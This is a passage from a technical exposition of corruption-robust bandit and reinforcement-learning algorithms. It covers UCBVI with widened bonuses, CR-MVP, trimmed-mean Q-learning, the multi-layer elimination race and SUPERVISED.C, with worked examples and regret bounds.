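In the earlier machine example, the learner had run a sound machine 64 times and repaired one 16 times. Its upper bounds at step 2 were 1.25 for running and 0.5 for repairing, so it ran the machine. To guard against ten corrupted episodes, it must add 40/n to each bonus. The bound for running rises to 1.875, and the bound for repairing rises to 3, which the cap reduces to 2. The learner now repairs the sound machine about 11 more times before the bound for repairing falls below 1.875. The larger bonuses cause these unnecessary repairs even when no adversary is present.

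To find the cost in general, add up the extra bonuses. A pair's first visit contributes up to H²C, its second H²C/2, its third H²C/3 and so on, for a total of order H²C log(TH). There are SA pairs, so corruption adds a term of order SAC. Together with the usual regret of UCBVI, this gives

√(SAT) + S²A + SAC,

up to factors of H and logarithms. The middle term comes from estimating the transition probabilities. Planning still takes one backward pass per episode, with on the order of HS²A operations.

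The corruption term stays below √(SAT) when C is less than √(T/(SA)). With ten states, two actions and a million episodes, that allows 223 corrupted episodes. Lykouris and colleagues' *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* states the same range for its simple adaptation of UCBVI, and says that the adaptation keeps the best known worst-case regret for uncorrupted data. As with bandits, a learner can therefore assume C = √(T/(SA)) without knowing the true value. The adaptation gives no bound in terms of the gap complexity G, which is one reason the paper develops a more elaborate algorithm.

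### Upper and lower bounds for known C

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, study a strong adversary that can replace the observed reward and next state with any other values after each action. Zhang (2021), in a lecture on this work, explains that the true state and reward stay the same, as when someone tampers with a robot's camera images. Regret counts the true rewards the learner earns. For example, if the adversary makes a machine in good condition look worn, the learner repairs it and loses the reward for running it.

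The algorithm Corruption Robust Monotonic Value Propagation (CR-MVP) also plans with an enlarged bonus. A false state causes the learner to record an observation under the wrong state-action pair, so the recorded number of visits n can be wrong by up to C. The bonus therefore includes a term of 4C / |n − C|, capped at 2. Its other terms are confidence widths based on the estimated variance, as in the better version of UCBVI, but with |n − C| in place of n.

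With total rewards of at most 1 per episode, the regret is of order √(SAT) + S²A + SAC, ignoring logarithmic factors, including those in H. For ten states, two actions, a million episodes and C = 100, the three terms are about 4,500, 200 and 2,000. The pseudocode runs a full backward pass after every step, which takes about H²S²A operations per episode. The accompanying slides define C as the number of corrupted time steps, but the abstract of the published version, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021), uses the number of corrupted episodes. The two numbers can differ by a factor of H.

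No algorithm can avoid the last term. The previous section gave a lower bound of order KC for bandits with a strong adversary, which Wu and colleagues also prove. Zhang gives the corresponding bound of order SAC for Markov decision processes, where state-action pairs replace arms. Knowing C therefore does not remove the factor SA under a strong adversary.

Wu and colleagues also consider unknown C. If an algorithm has regret of order √T + T^α C^β for every C and T, then α + β/2 must be at least 1. The bounds KC² (α = 0, β = 2) and KC√T (α = 1/2, β = 1) from the previous section both meet this condition with equality.

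Wu and colleagues give a case where the learner knows C. In a block Markov decision process, the learner sees an observation, such as an image, instead of the state. Each observation can come from only one state, so the learner can train a decoder that recovers the state with some error rate ε. A decoding error has the same effect as an adversary that replaces one state with another. The corruption level C is then about εHT, and the learner controls ε.

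Training the decoder adds regret proportional to 1/ε, and its mistakes add about εSAHT. Setting ε to 1/√T makes both terms of order √T. For a million episodes, the decoder may then misread one observation in a thousand.

### A known fraction of false rewards

Sometimes the learner knows the rate of corruption rather than its total. In Huber's contamination model, each reward is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from a distribution that the adversary chooses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, corruption shifts an arm's average by at most ε, however often the learner plays that arm, so the confidence width becomes w(n) + ε.

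This knowledge can greatly reduce the number of plays needed. Let ε be 0.01 in the ten-arm example, so that about 10,000 of the million rewards are false. A learner that knew only C = 10,000 would need more than 200,000 plays per arm to detect a gap of 0.1, and would run out of rounds. With the width w(n) + 0.01, elimination needs about 17,300 plays per arm if every reward is genuine, and about 23,200 if the adversary sets every false reward to 0 for the best arm and to 1 for the others. In the second case, the regret is about 20,900.

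The adversary can hide a smaller gap. Suppose the better of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.5. The adversary can make them look identical by setting the false rewards to 0 for the first arm and to a suitable mixture of 0 and 1 for the second. A learner that cannot tell which is better loses 0.005 per round on average, or 5,000 over a million rounds. Kapoor and colleagues proved in 2019 that regret of order εT is unavoidable in general in this model, according to *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026).

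### Trimmed means and medians of means

If rewards have no upper or lower limit, a wider interval does not help, because a single corrupted reward can move an average by any amount. The learner then needs a different estimate of the mean.

A trimmed mean limits the influence of extreme values. Maity and Mitra use a version by Lugosi and Mendelson, which splits the n rewards of an arm into two halves. The learner sorts the first half and finds a low and a high cut-off, each leaving a fraction

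8ε + 24 log(4/δ) / n

of the values outside, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. It then moves any value in the second half that lies beyond a cut-off to that cut-off, and averages the result. For 10,000 rewards with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, each cut-off leaves about 9.4% of the values outside. Because the cut-offs come from separate data, they do not depend on the values that the learner averages.

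A median of means has a similar effect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rewards are false. The learner divides the rewards into 40 groups of 25, averages each group and takes the median of the 40 averages. The false rewards can spoil at most 10 groups, so at least 30 averages are genuine, and the median stays within their range. Larger groups have more precise averages, but if the groups are too large, the adversary can spoil half of them. Group size is therefore limited to the order of 1/ε. At that size, the error of a group's average is of order σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the genuine rewards.

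The trimmed mean has an error of order σ(√ε + √(log(1/δ) / n)). The second term vanishes as n grows, but the first does not. No estimator can do better if the only assumption is that the variance is finite. For example, a reward of 10 that occurs one time in a hundred adds 0.1 to the mean but only about 1 to the variance. With ε = 0.01, no estimator can distinguish these rewards from corrupted ones, so an error of order 0.1 is unavoidable.

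Either estimate can replace the average in UCB or elimination, with its error bound as the confidence width. Both estimates take more memory and computation than an ordinary average, which needs only a running sum and a count. They require storing the arm's rewards, and recomputing an estimate after n plays takes on the order of n operations.

### Q-learning with trimmed means

Maity and Mitra apply the trimmed mean to Q-learning, which estimates the Q-function without estimating transition probabilities. There are no episodes in their setting. The process runs indefinitely, and a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k as much as an immediate one, for a discount factor γ below 1. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the learner updates

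Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r̂(s, a) + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all a′],

where α is the step size. The method is asynchronous, meaning that each step updates only the pair that the learner has just visited. Ordinary Q-learning uses the latest reward in place of r̂(s, a). The robust version uses the trimmed mean of all rewards seen so far for that pair.

A trimmed mean can still fail badly in rare cases, and one huge estimate would spread to other states through later updates. The learner therefore replaces any estimate outside a plausible range with 0. The range is initially zero, so the learner ignores all rewards until it has probably visited every state-action pair often enough. After that, the range narrows as data accumulates.

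The guarantee assumes that the adversary falsifies each reward independently with probability ε below 1/2 and never changes transitions. False rewards may be arbitrarily large, and genuine ones need only have finite variance. A fixed policy collects the data and must visit every state-action pair regularly. The learner must be given ε, or an upper limit on it, and λ, the long-run frequency of the least-visited pair. It also needs limits on the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, although a second version of the algorithm replaces these limits with a plausible range that grows with time.

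Let σ be the larger of those two limits. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any Q-value is of order

σ log T × √(log(SAT/δ)) / (λ^(3/2) (1 − γ)^(5/2) √T) + σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)),

apart from a small term for the initial error. This assumes that the states are independent draws from their long-run distribution. For data from a single continuous run, the learner keeps only every τ-th observation, where τ is long enough for the process to nearly forget its earlier state. This multiplies the first term by √τ.

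Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √ε / (1 − γ) times the standard deviation of the rewards. Their upper bound depends on ε and γ in the same way but is larger by a factor of at least 1/λ. If genuine rewards have no randomness, the lower bound is zero, and the median of a pair's rewards is exactly right once most of them are genuine.

The factor 1/λ makes the guarantee vacuous in the first test environment, which has 25 states, 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.7 and mean rewards between 0 and 10. With 250 state-action pairs, λ is at most 0.004. For ε = 0.001, the second term is therefore at least 263 before any constants, while no true Q-value exceeds 34. The algorithm works much better than this bound guarantees. In 100 runs for each setting, with an adversary that subtracted 10,000 from up to 1% of the rewards, the robust version settled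 near the correct Q-function, while ordinary Q-learning had large errors.

Further tests used standard small environments with up to 30% corruption of selected rewards. In one of them, CliffWalking, the learner must walk along a cliff without falling, and the adversary sometimes replaced the penalty for falling with a large positive reward. The rewards recorded in training could therefore be high even when the learner fell. Maity and Mitra therefore tested the learned policies without corruption, where the best possible total is about −13, and again found that the robust version did better. All these tests compared the method with ordinary Q-learning, which has no protection against corruption, so they don't show how it compares with other robust methods.

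A bound on the error of the Q-function does not bound the regret. In the first environment, subtracting 10,000 from one reward in a thousand lowers every average by 10 and every Q-value by about 33. All actions lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, and a learner could have this large error without any regret. A learner can also have high regret and still end with accurate Q-values, because the fixed policy that collects its data must keep trying every action, including bad ones. In the ten-arm example, choosing arms uniformly at random gives a regret of 0.09 per round, or 90,000 over a million rounds, however precise the final estimates are.

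## Unknown corruption in bandits: parallel layers of elimination

Wider confidence intervals require a value for C, and with them the learner loses at least 2C per wrong arm even when no rewards are corrupted. Lykouris and colleagues address both problems with sub-sampling, which means running a cautious learner on only a random fraction of the rounds. An adversary that cannot predict which rounds these are has to spread its corruption over all rounds, so most of it falls on rounds the cautious learner does not use.

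### A fast and a slow copy

The simplest version still assumes the learner knows C. It runs two copies of active arm elimination, each with its own averages and counts. In each round, the slow copy chooses the arm with probability 1/C, and otherwise the fast copy does. After a copy has played an arm n times, the arm's confidence width is √(L/n) in the fast copy and √(L/n) + 2L/n in the slow one, where L = log(8KT/δ) and δ is the failure probability.

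When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. Eliminations do not pass in the other direction, because early corruption may have caused the fast copy to drop a good arm. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays any arm that remains in the slow copy.

The slow copy's width needs no C term because this copy receives little corruption. The adversary must choose its corruption before the learner randomly selects which copy moves. If it changes the reward of the slow copy's next arm by c, the slow copy therefore receives c with probability 1/C and nothing otherwise. Its expected total corruption over all rounds is at most C × 1/C = 1.

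A single run can meet more corruption than the average. The adversary may react to earlier rounds, so the amounts met in different rounds are not independent, but each draw is independent of everything the adversary has done so far. The running sum of the differences between the corruption met and its expected value is therefore a martingale, meaning that its next step averages zero whatever has happened before. Each difference is at most 1, and their variances add up to at most 2. A Bernstein-type inequality then limits the sum to ln(1/δ) + 2(e − 2), except with probability δ. Since 2(e − 2) is less than 2, adding the average of 1 gives a total of at most ln(1/δ) + 3. For δ = 0.01 this is 7.6, regardless of C, and the term 2L/n easily covers it.

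In the ten-arm example with C = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, L is 22.8. Without corruption, the fast copy drops each suboptimal arm after about 9,100 plays, and the slow copy plays only about 1,000 times in the whole run. The regret is about 8,300, compared with 37,200 for elimination with intervals widened for the same C.

However, an adversary can mislead the fast copy with only about 100 units of corruption, and the slow copy takes a long time to correct the error. The slow copy needs about 109,000 moves to eliminate the wrong arms. At one move per thousand rounds, that takes about 109 million rounds, so the slow copy never corrects the error in a run of one million rounds.

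### One layer for each power of two

When C is unknown, the learner can run a range of such copies. The multi-layer active arm elimination race uses log₂ T copies, called layers. In each round it selects one layer at random, layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the small leftover probability goes to layer 1. With a million rounds there are 20 layers. Layer 1 is selected in about half of the rounds, layer 10 in about one in a thousand, and layer 20 about once in the whole run. Slower layers are unnecessary because C cannot exceed T.

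All layers use the same width, √(L/n) + L/n, now with L = log(4KT log T / δ), and differ only in how often the algorithm selects them. Layer ℓ receives at most 1 unit of corruption on average if 2^ℓ ≥ C. The most frequently selected layer that satisfies this condition is layer 4 for C = 10 and layer 10 for C = 1,000.

Each round has four steps:

1. The learner draws a layer ℓ.
2. Among the arms still active in that layer, it plays the one that the layer has played least.
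3. It updates the layer's average and count for this arm. The other layers do not use the observation.
4. If an arm's whole interval now lies below that of another active arm in the layer, the learner drops the lower arm from layer ℓ and from every faster layer.

The last step, global elimination, ensures that every arm active in one layer is also active in all slower layers. A layer can drop an arm only by comparing it with another active arm, so its own comparisons always leave at least one. Only a slower layer can remove the last arm, so the slowest layer always has an arm to play. If the learner draws an empty layer, it plays any arm from the fastest nonempty layer and does not record the reward.

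### An early attack on layer 1

In the ten-arm example with δ = 0.01, L is about 25.1, so the term L/n accounts for about 25 units of corruption in any layer. An adversary with C = 10 therefore has too little corruption to mislead even layer 1.

Now suppose C is 1,000. The adversary can work out which arm each layer would play next, but not which layer will play. It uses the earlier attack on elimination against layer 1, falsifying the rewards of the best arm and one wrong arm whenever layer 1 would play either of them next. Layer 1 drops the best arm after playing each arm 188 times, which takes about 3,760 rounds. Another layer plays in half of the corrupted rounds, so the attack uses about 414 units of corruption, twice as much as if layer 1 played every time.

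Layer 2 makes about 940 moves in this period. The adversary is usually targeting a different arm from the one layer 2 plays next, so layer 2 receives only about 10 units of corruption, which its confidence intervals cover. It drops the nine wrong arms at about round 450,000, after playing each about 11,200 times. Global elimination then removes the same nine arms from layer 1, which has no arms left because it had already dropped the best one.

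| After round | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layers 4 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all ten arms | all ten arms | all ten arms | all ten arms |
| 3,760 | nine wrong arms | all ten arms | all ten arms | all ten arms |
| 450,000 | none | best arm | all ten arms | all ten arms |
| 890,000 | none | best arm | best arm | all ten arms |

From round 450,000 on, whenever the learner draws layer 1, it plays the only arm left in layer 2, which is the best one. The total regret is about 54,000, compared with almost 100,000 for a single elimination learner under the same attack.

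Running many layers also increases regret when there is no attack, from 9,950 for a single elimination learner to about 41,000. This is because layers 1, 2 and 3 must each eliminate the wrong arms with their own data, and layers 4 to 20 never collect enough data to do so.

With about 830 units of corruption, the adversary can mislead layer 2 instead, which also removes the best arm from layer 1. Layer 3 corrects this only around round 900,000, and the regret rises to about 88,000. Misleading layer 3 would take about 1,650 units. Each further layer doubles both the corruption needed to mislead it and the time until the next layer corrects the error.

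This doubling requires a weak adversary, because a strong one can often infer from the arm which layer chose it. By corrupting only the rounds in which layer 3 chooses the arm, a strong adversary could mislead that layer with about 207 units of corruption.

### Where the factor K·C / gap comes from

Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the race is at most of order

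Σ [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T] / Δ(a) × log(KT/δ),

where the sum runs over the wrong arms. The proof treats the layers that can tolerate the corruption separately from the faster ones. The dividing line is layer ℓ⋆ = ⌈log₂ C⌉, which Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues later call the critically tolerant layer.

With high probability, layer ℓ⋆ and all slower layers each receive less than L units of corruption. Their intervals are then wide enough, as in the case of known C, with L in place of C. None of these layers drops the best arm, and each plays a wrong arm a at most 16L/Δ(a)² + 8L/Δ(a) ≤ 24L/Δ(a)² times, so arm a adds at most 24L/Δ(a) to the regret per layer. There are at most log₂ T such layers, so the total is of order log T × log(KT/δ) / Δ(a), the second part of the bound.

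The faster layers' estimates may be wrong for any arm, so the proof only limits how long these layers can keep playing it. They must stop playing arm a once layer ℓ⋆ eliminates it. Layer ℓ⋆ has to play arm a on the order of L/Δ(a)² times first, and since it takes turns among up to K arms, it may need K times as many plays in total. It plays on average at least once every 2C rounds, so eliminating arm a can take on the order of K·C·L/Δ(a)² rounds. The faster layers could play arm a in nearly all of those rounds. Each play adds Δ(a) to the regret, so the arm can add regret of order K·C·L/Δ(a).

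The same argument applies when the learner draws an empty layer. Layer ℓ⋆ still contains the best arm, so the replacement arm always comes from layer ℓ⋆ or a faster one, and layer ℓ⋆ cannot yet have eliminated that replacement.

The probability that layer ℓ⋆ does not move for M rounds is at most exp(−M/(2C)), so a wait between moves exceeds 2C log(1/δ′) with probability at most δ′. Allowing for the longest wait in the run adds another logarithmic factor to the corruption term. This factor is unnecessary when bounding expected regret, for which Lykouris and colleagues give a bound of order Σ (K·C + log T) / Δ(a) × log(KT).

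Here the corruption term is divided by the gap, which cancels out in the bound for known C. In the race, C determines how long a reliable layer takes to collect enough ordinary random data. The amount needed grows as 1/Δ(a)², and each play of arm a adds Δ(a) to the regret, so the product grows as 1/Δ(a).

The regret bound changes little when C is unknown. For corrupted rewards, *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) lists the same order of regret for the two-copy version, which is given C, and for the full race. On uncorrupted data, the full race's regret is larger by only a factor of log T.

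### The bound in the ten-arm example

The nine inverse gaps add up to 90, so the leading term K·C·Σ 1/Δ(a), ignoring constants and logarithms, is 9,000 for C = 10 and 900,000 for C = 1,000. Regret cannot exceed 100,000, so the bound is uninformative for C = 1,000. Including the logarithm from the bound on expected regret raises the term for C = 10 to about 145,000, which makes the bound uninformative there too, even though an adversary with so little corruption cannot mislead any layer.

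The proof overestimates the regret partly because it counts the same waiting time once for every wrong arm, even though the learner plays only one arm per round. If all gaps are equal, counting each round once reduces the leading term to K·C/Δ, which is 1,000 for C = 10 and 100,000 for C = 1,000.

The bound becomes more useful in longer runs because it grows only with the logarithm of T. Over a billion rounds, the largest possible regret is 100 million, while the corruption term for expected regret is about 207,000 for C = 10 and 21 million for C = 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

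In a million rounds without corruption, a single elimination learner that assumes C = √(T/K) has less than half the regret of the race. But its regret grows like √T, while the race's grows like (log T)², so the race is better in long runs with large gaps.

The race has a weaker guarantee when gaps are small. Balancing small gaps against large ones, as for uncorrupted bandits, gives regret of order K√(CT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Assuming a fixed corruption level instead keeps regret at order √(KT), as long as the true C is no larger than assumed. Gupta and colleagues later removed the multiplication by C from the regret bound by never eliminating an arm permanently.

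For very large C, Lykouris and colleagues sketch a variant that replaces the slowest layers with an algorithm by Auer and Chiang that handles both random and adversarial rewards. The learner chooses an exponent α below 1/2 and runs this algorithm with probability T^(−α). The race's guarantee then holds for C up to T^α. For larger C, the expected corrupted regret is at most of order T^(α + 1/2), ignoring logarithms. With α = 1/4 and a million rounds, T^α is about 32 and T^(α + 1/2) is about 32,000.

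### Computation and other uses of the layers

The race stores one average and one count for each arm in each layer, so it uses memory of order K log T. The ten-arm example needs 200 averages and 200 counts. Each round takes on the order of K operations to find the least-played arm and compare the intervals in one layer. Global elimination removes each arm from each layer at most once, so it adds at most about K log T operations over the whole run. The learner needs T to set the number of layers and the confidence widths.

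*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) uses the same layers to choose ranked lists of items. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) adapts them to a continuous range of arms, such as prices, where similar arms have similar mean rewards. At the end of an epoch, each layer eliminates whole regions and divides the remaining ones more finely. Waiting until then takes less computation than checking after every round but removes bad regions later. The ratio between the tolerances of neighbouring layers is adjustable. A larger ratio means fewer layers with more data each, but increases the regret bound.

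For a weak adversary, this bound is of order C^(1/(d+2)) × T^((d+1)/(d+2)) when C is at least 1, ignoring logarithms. Here d describes how quickly the number of near-optimal regions grows as the regions shrink. When d is 0, the bound becomes √(CT), which matches the worst-case dependence on C and T for finitely many arms. Kang and colleagues prove a lower bound of only order C and leave open whether an algorithm can avoid multiplying C by a power of T.

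They also ran simulations with 50,000 or 60,000 rounds and corruption levels of 0, 3,000 and 4,500. The layered algorithm was the most robust of the three they compared, while a standard algorithm without protection had linear regret under attack. The attacker saw the chosen arm before corrupting the reward. The theory does not cover an adversary this strong, but the layered algorithm still performed well. However, both attacks were adapted from existing ones and neither targeted a particular layer, so the results do not show the algorithm's worst-case performance.

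## Parallel layers in tabular Markov decision processes

A direct translation of the race would give each layer a set of active actions for each state and step, draw one layer at random for each episode, and have that layer try its active actions equally often. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris and colleagues prove that this way of exploring fails badly even without corruption. Their algorithm, SUPERVISED.C, keeps the layers and the sub-sampling, but its layers plan with UCBVI, and several can take part in the same episode.

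### Elimination on a combination lock

Playing all remaining arms equally often works for a bandit because each of them then gets at least 1/K of the plays. In a Markov decision process, a sequence of random actions rarely matches a good policy, as the combination lock example showed.

The proof uses such a lock with H + 1 states, one for each step of the correct combination and one dead end. Action 1 leads from each state to the next. Any other action leads to the dead end, where the learner stays until the episode ends. The only reward is a reward of 1 for taking action 1 in the last state of the combination.

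Suppose a dummy lock has the same states and transitions but never gives a reward. All its actions are equally good, so a learner with correct confidence intervals cannot eliminate any of them. The real lock and the dummy produce the same data until the learner enters the full combination, so until then it cannot eliminate any actions in the real lock either. It therefore keeps drawing actions at random and finds the combination with probability 1/A^H per episode.

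The proof requires only that the learner's intervals are correct with probability at least 1/2 on every problem. Over T ≤ A^H/4 episodes, the learner finds the combination with probability at most 1/4. So with probability at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, it eliminates nothing in the whole run and loses almost 1 per episode. Its expected regret is at least T/8, so it grows linearly over a number of episodes exponential in H. With two actions and 22 steps, A^H/4 is just over a million, so the expected regret over a million episodes is at least 125,000. UCBVI avoids this by giving bonuses to rarely tried actions.

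### Two obstacles to supervision

Each layer therefore has to plan optimistically. But the race also requires faster layers to drop the actions that robust layers have eliminated, and UCBVI does not establish that an action is bad. It only stops choosing an action when another has a higher upper bound.

In the two-step machine example, the upper bounds at step 1 after 140 episodes were 1.28 for repairing the worn machine and 0.8 for running it. Subtracting the bonuses instead of adding them gives a lower bound of 0.4 for repairing. UCBVI repairs the machine because that action has the higher upper bound. But running it could still be better, since its upper bound of 0.8 exceeds the lower bound for repairing, so these bounds don't justify forbidding a faster layer to run it.

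The other obstacle is that different layers visit different states, which Lykouris and colleagues call trajectory mismatch. In a bandit, all layers choose among the same arms. In the machine example, if false data leads a fast layer to run the worn machine at step 1, that layer always has a worn machine at step 2, whereas a robust layer that repairs first has one in only a quarter of its episodes. In a larger process, the robust layer might never visit the states where the fast layer spends its time. It would then have no data to rule out the fast layer's bad actions there, even after many episodes of its own.

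### Passing active sets from layer to layer

SUPERVISED.C has about log₂(HT) layers, where HT is the total number of steps in the run. Before each episode, it goes through the layers from the most robust to the fastest. Each layer does the following:

1. It receives a set of active actions for every state and step from the next more robust layer. The most robust layer starts with all actions.
2. It makes a backward pass to compute an upper bound Q⁺ and a lower bound Q⁻ on the Q-function.
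3. It chooses as its policy the active action with the highest Q⁺ in each state and step.
4. It passes an active action on to the next faster layer only if the action's Q⁺ is at least as high as the highest Q⁻ among the active actions.

The lower bounds provide the missing certificate that an action is suboptimal, because they let the algorithm compare intervals as in active arm elimination. Unlike global elimination in the bandit race, the exclusion lasts only one episode, because the algorithm rebuilds all the sets before the next.

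Let ℓ⋆ again be the critically tolerant layer, the fastest one with 2^ℓ ≥ C. All faster layers choose only from actions that layer ℓ⋆ has not ruled out, even if corruption makes their own estimates false.

### Switching layers during an episode

Each episode starts in layer 1. Before every step, including the first, the algorithm draws the layer again. From layer ℓ it moves to a more robust layer m with probability

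2^(−(m − ℓ)) / (2mH),

and otherwise it stays in layer ℓ. It never moves back to a faster layer. The current layer's policy chooses the action. When the episode ends, the algorithm adds all of its data to the data set of the layer that made the last choice. It also keeps a common data set of all episodes.

These switches solve trajectory mismatch. A robust layer can take over at any step, in whatever state the faster layer has reached, and usually stays in control until the end of the episode. It therefore collects data on how to continue from the states that faster layers visit.

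The probabilities also have to keep the robust layers' own data mostly clean. For every layer ℓ above the first, an episode reaches that layer's data with probability below 2^(−ℓ). The proof is by induction. Suppose that an episode passes through a faster layer f with probability at most 2^(1 − f), which is trivially true for layer 1. From there it has at most H chances to jump to layer ℓ, so the route through f has a probability of at most

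2^(1 − f) × H × 2^(−(ℓ − f)) / (2ℓH) = 2^(−ℓ) / ℓ.

Only ℓ − 1 layers are faster than ℓ, so the routes have a total probability of at most (ℓ − 1)/ℓ × 2^(−ℓ). The factor H in the denominator of the jump probability offsets the number of chances to jump, and the factor m offsets the number of layers from which a jump can start.

Layer 1 keeps about 82% of the episodes, compared with half of the rounds in the bandit race. The other layers receive less data than their bandit counterparts because the algorithm spreads the switches over all H steps.

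The adversary is weak, so sub-sampling works as it does in the bandit race. If C episodes are corrupted, each layer ℓ > 1 with 2^ℓ ≥ C receives at most one of them on average. With high probability, every layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C, including layer 1 if C ≤ 2, receives at most 2 log(16ℓ²/δ) corrupted episodes. For layer 10 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 24, even though the layer has to tolerate a C of up to 1,024.

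### Two sets of estimates

Every layer estimates the rewards and transition probabilities twice, once from its own sub-sampled data and once from the common data. Let n_ℓ be the number of times a state-action pair occurs in layer ℓ's own data, and n the number of times it occurs in the common data. The two bonuses are

own data: 2H√(2Λ / n_ℓ) + 2H² log(16ℓ²/δ) / n_ℓ,

common data: 2H√(2Λ′ / n) + 2^ℓ H² / n,

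each with a cap of H. Here Λ and Λ′ are logarithms of order log(SAHT/δ). Both formulas have the form of the enlarged UCBVI bonus for known corruption. The bonus for the layer's own data allows for the few corrupted episodes that sub-sampling lets through. Sub-sampling does not protect the common data, so that bonus must allow for 2^ℓ corrupted episodes.

At each step of the backward pass, the layer computes an upper bound from each set of estimates and takes the smaller one, or H if both exceed H. For the lower bound, it takes the larger of the two results, or 0 if both are negative. The calculations for both sets use the same combined bounds for the next step, so a tight bound from one data set at a late step also improves the bounds computed from the other at earlier steps.

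Which bonus is smaller depends on which layers' episodes include the pair. For example, consider layer 10 in a run of a million episodes with two states, two actions, two steps and δ = 0.01. If the pair appears 1,000 times, all in layer 10's episodes, then n_ℓ and n are both 1,000. The bonus is about 1.4 for the layer's own data but reaches the cap of 2 for the common data. If the other layers' episodes bring n up to a million, the bonus for the common data falls to 0.04.

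In the bandit race, the time a fast layer could spend on a bad arm depended on how soon layer ℓ⋆ eliminated the arm. SUPERVISED.C also uses the common data to replace this argument. Each time a fast layer takes a doubtful action, n increases and layer ℓ⋆'s bonus for that action shrinks.

### An episode with one switch

Suppose the machine example has a third step, so that H = 3, and the machine again starts worn. Repairing it at step 1 and acting optimally afterwards is now worth 1.7, while running it first is worth 1. Suppose also that early corrupted episodes have made repairs look useless, so that layer 1's estimates favor running the worn machine. Layer 3 allows for more corruption and its estimates favor repair, but its intervals are still too wide to rule out running.

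1. Before step 1, the algorithm stays in layer 1, which has a probability of about 0.94. Layer 1 runs the worn machine and earns 0.2.
2. Before step 2, the algorithm moves from layer 1 to layer 3. The probability of this move is 2^(−2) / (2 × 3 × 3) = 1/72, or about 0.014. Layer 3 finds a worn machine and repairs it, and the repair succeeds.
3. Before step 3, the algorithm stays in layer 3 with probability 0.96. Layer 3 runs the sound machine and earns 1.

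The episode earns 1.2 in total, while layer 1 on its own would have earned 0.6 without attempting a repair. All three observations go into layer 3's own data and the common data, and none go into layer 1's own data, even though layer 1 was in control at step 1.

This sequence of layers occurs about once in 80 episodes. With enough data from such episodes, layer 3's lower bound for repairing a worn machine at step 1 rises above its upper bound for running it. Layer 3 then removes running from the active set, and layer 1 has to repair the machine regardless of its own data.

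### The regret bound

Let C be the number of corrupted episodes, or 1 if there are none. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of SUPERVISED.C is at most of order

C × min{H^(7/2) √(SAT), H⁴ G} + H⁶ (S²AC + SAC²),

leaving out logarithmic factors. This is their Theorem 2.1, with T as the number of episodes instead of steps. The algorithm needs neither C nor the gap complexity G, and the smaller of the two terms in the minimum applies automatically.

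The theorem uses a stricter comparison than clean regret, because in a corrupted episode the learner competes with the best policy for the corrupted process. An episode's total reward is at most H, so this adds at most CH to the clean regret. Under this definition, the learner cannot avoid an extra loss of order CH in the worst case, because the adversary can remove the reward from every action except the one the learner is least likely to choose.

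The following table shows how the bound depends on C for ten states, two actions and a million episodes. It omits constants, logarithms and powers of H, and the last column uses an assumed value of G.

| C | With C√(SAT) as the first term | With C × G as the first term, G = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,700 | 420 |
| 10 | 48,700 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 667,000 | 240,000 |

By the same count, UCBVI with a bonus that allows for 223 corrupted episodes has a bound of about 9,100 for any C up to 223. Lykouris and colleagues acknowledge that SUPERVISED.C has no advantage over this simpler method when C is a power of T and the gaps are too small to help. If C = T^α with α up to 1/2, the leading term for SUPERVISED.C grows like T^(1/2 + α), while the leading term for the simpler method grows like √T.

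The advantage appears when the gaps are large and there is little corruption. The allowance for 223 corrupted episodes alone adds about 4,500 to the simpler method's bound, and a suitable allowance grows with the square root of T. With a hundred times as many episodes, the allowance would add about 45,000, while the entries in the last column would increase only through their logarithms. A learner could reduce the allowance to about log T to keep its regret logarithmic, but would then have no guarantee if C grows like any power of T.

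The powers of H make the guarantee much weaker than it appears in the table. With ten steps per episode, H⁶S²A is 200 million even for C = 1, while the largest possible regret over a million episodes is 10 million. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is informative only after at least 20 million episodes. Lykouris and colleagues did not try to minimize these powers, and say that only one extra factor of H over the best methods for uncorrupted data seems inherent in their technique.

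### Comparison with optimistic planning

The proof extends the usual analysis of UCBVI, which relies on the Bellman error of the upper bounds. This is the amount by which Q⁺(h, s, a) exceeds

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⁺(h + 1, s′),

where V⁺ is the highest Q⁺ among the active actions. Imagine a second process with the same transitions, in which each reward is larger by the Bellman error. The value of UCBVI's policy in that process is exactly V⁺. Since V⁺ is at least the best possible value in the true process, the policy's shortfall is at most the expected sum of the Bellman errors along its own path. These errors are small for pairs that the learner has visited often.

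A fast layer in SUPERVISED.C may not choose the action with the highest upper bound in layer ℓ⋆. Let Q⁺ and Q⁻ now be the upper and lower bounds of layer ℓ⋆, and let V⁺ and V⁻ be their highest values among its active actions. Every action that layer ℓ⋆ passes on to faster layers has a Q⁺ of at least V⁻, so the chosen action's upper bound is at most V⁺ − V⁻ below the highest one. This difference is at most the expected sum of the upper and lower errors that layer ℓ⋆ would encounter if it took over in this state and finished the episode.

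The shortfall of a fast layer's policy is therefore at most the sum of two quantities:

- the expected Bellman errors along the path that the policy actually takes;
- for each step h, the expected errors from step h onwards on a hypothetical path that follows the fast layer until step h and layer ℓ⋆ afterwards.

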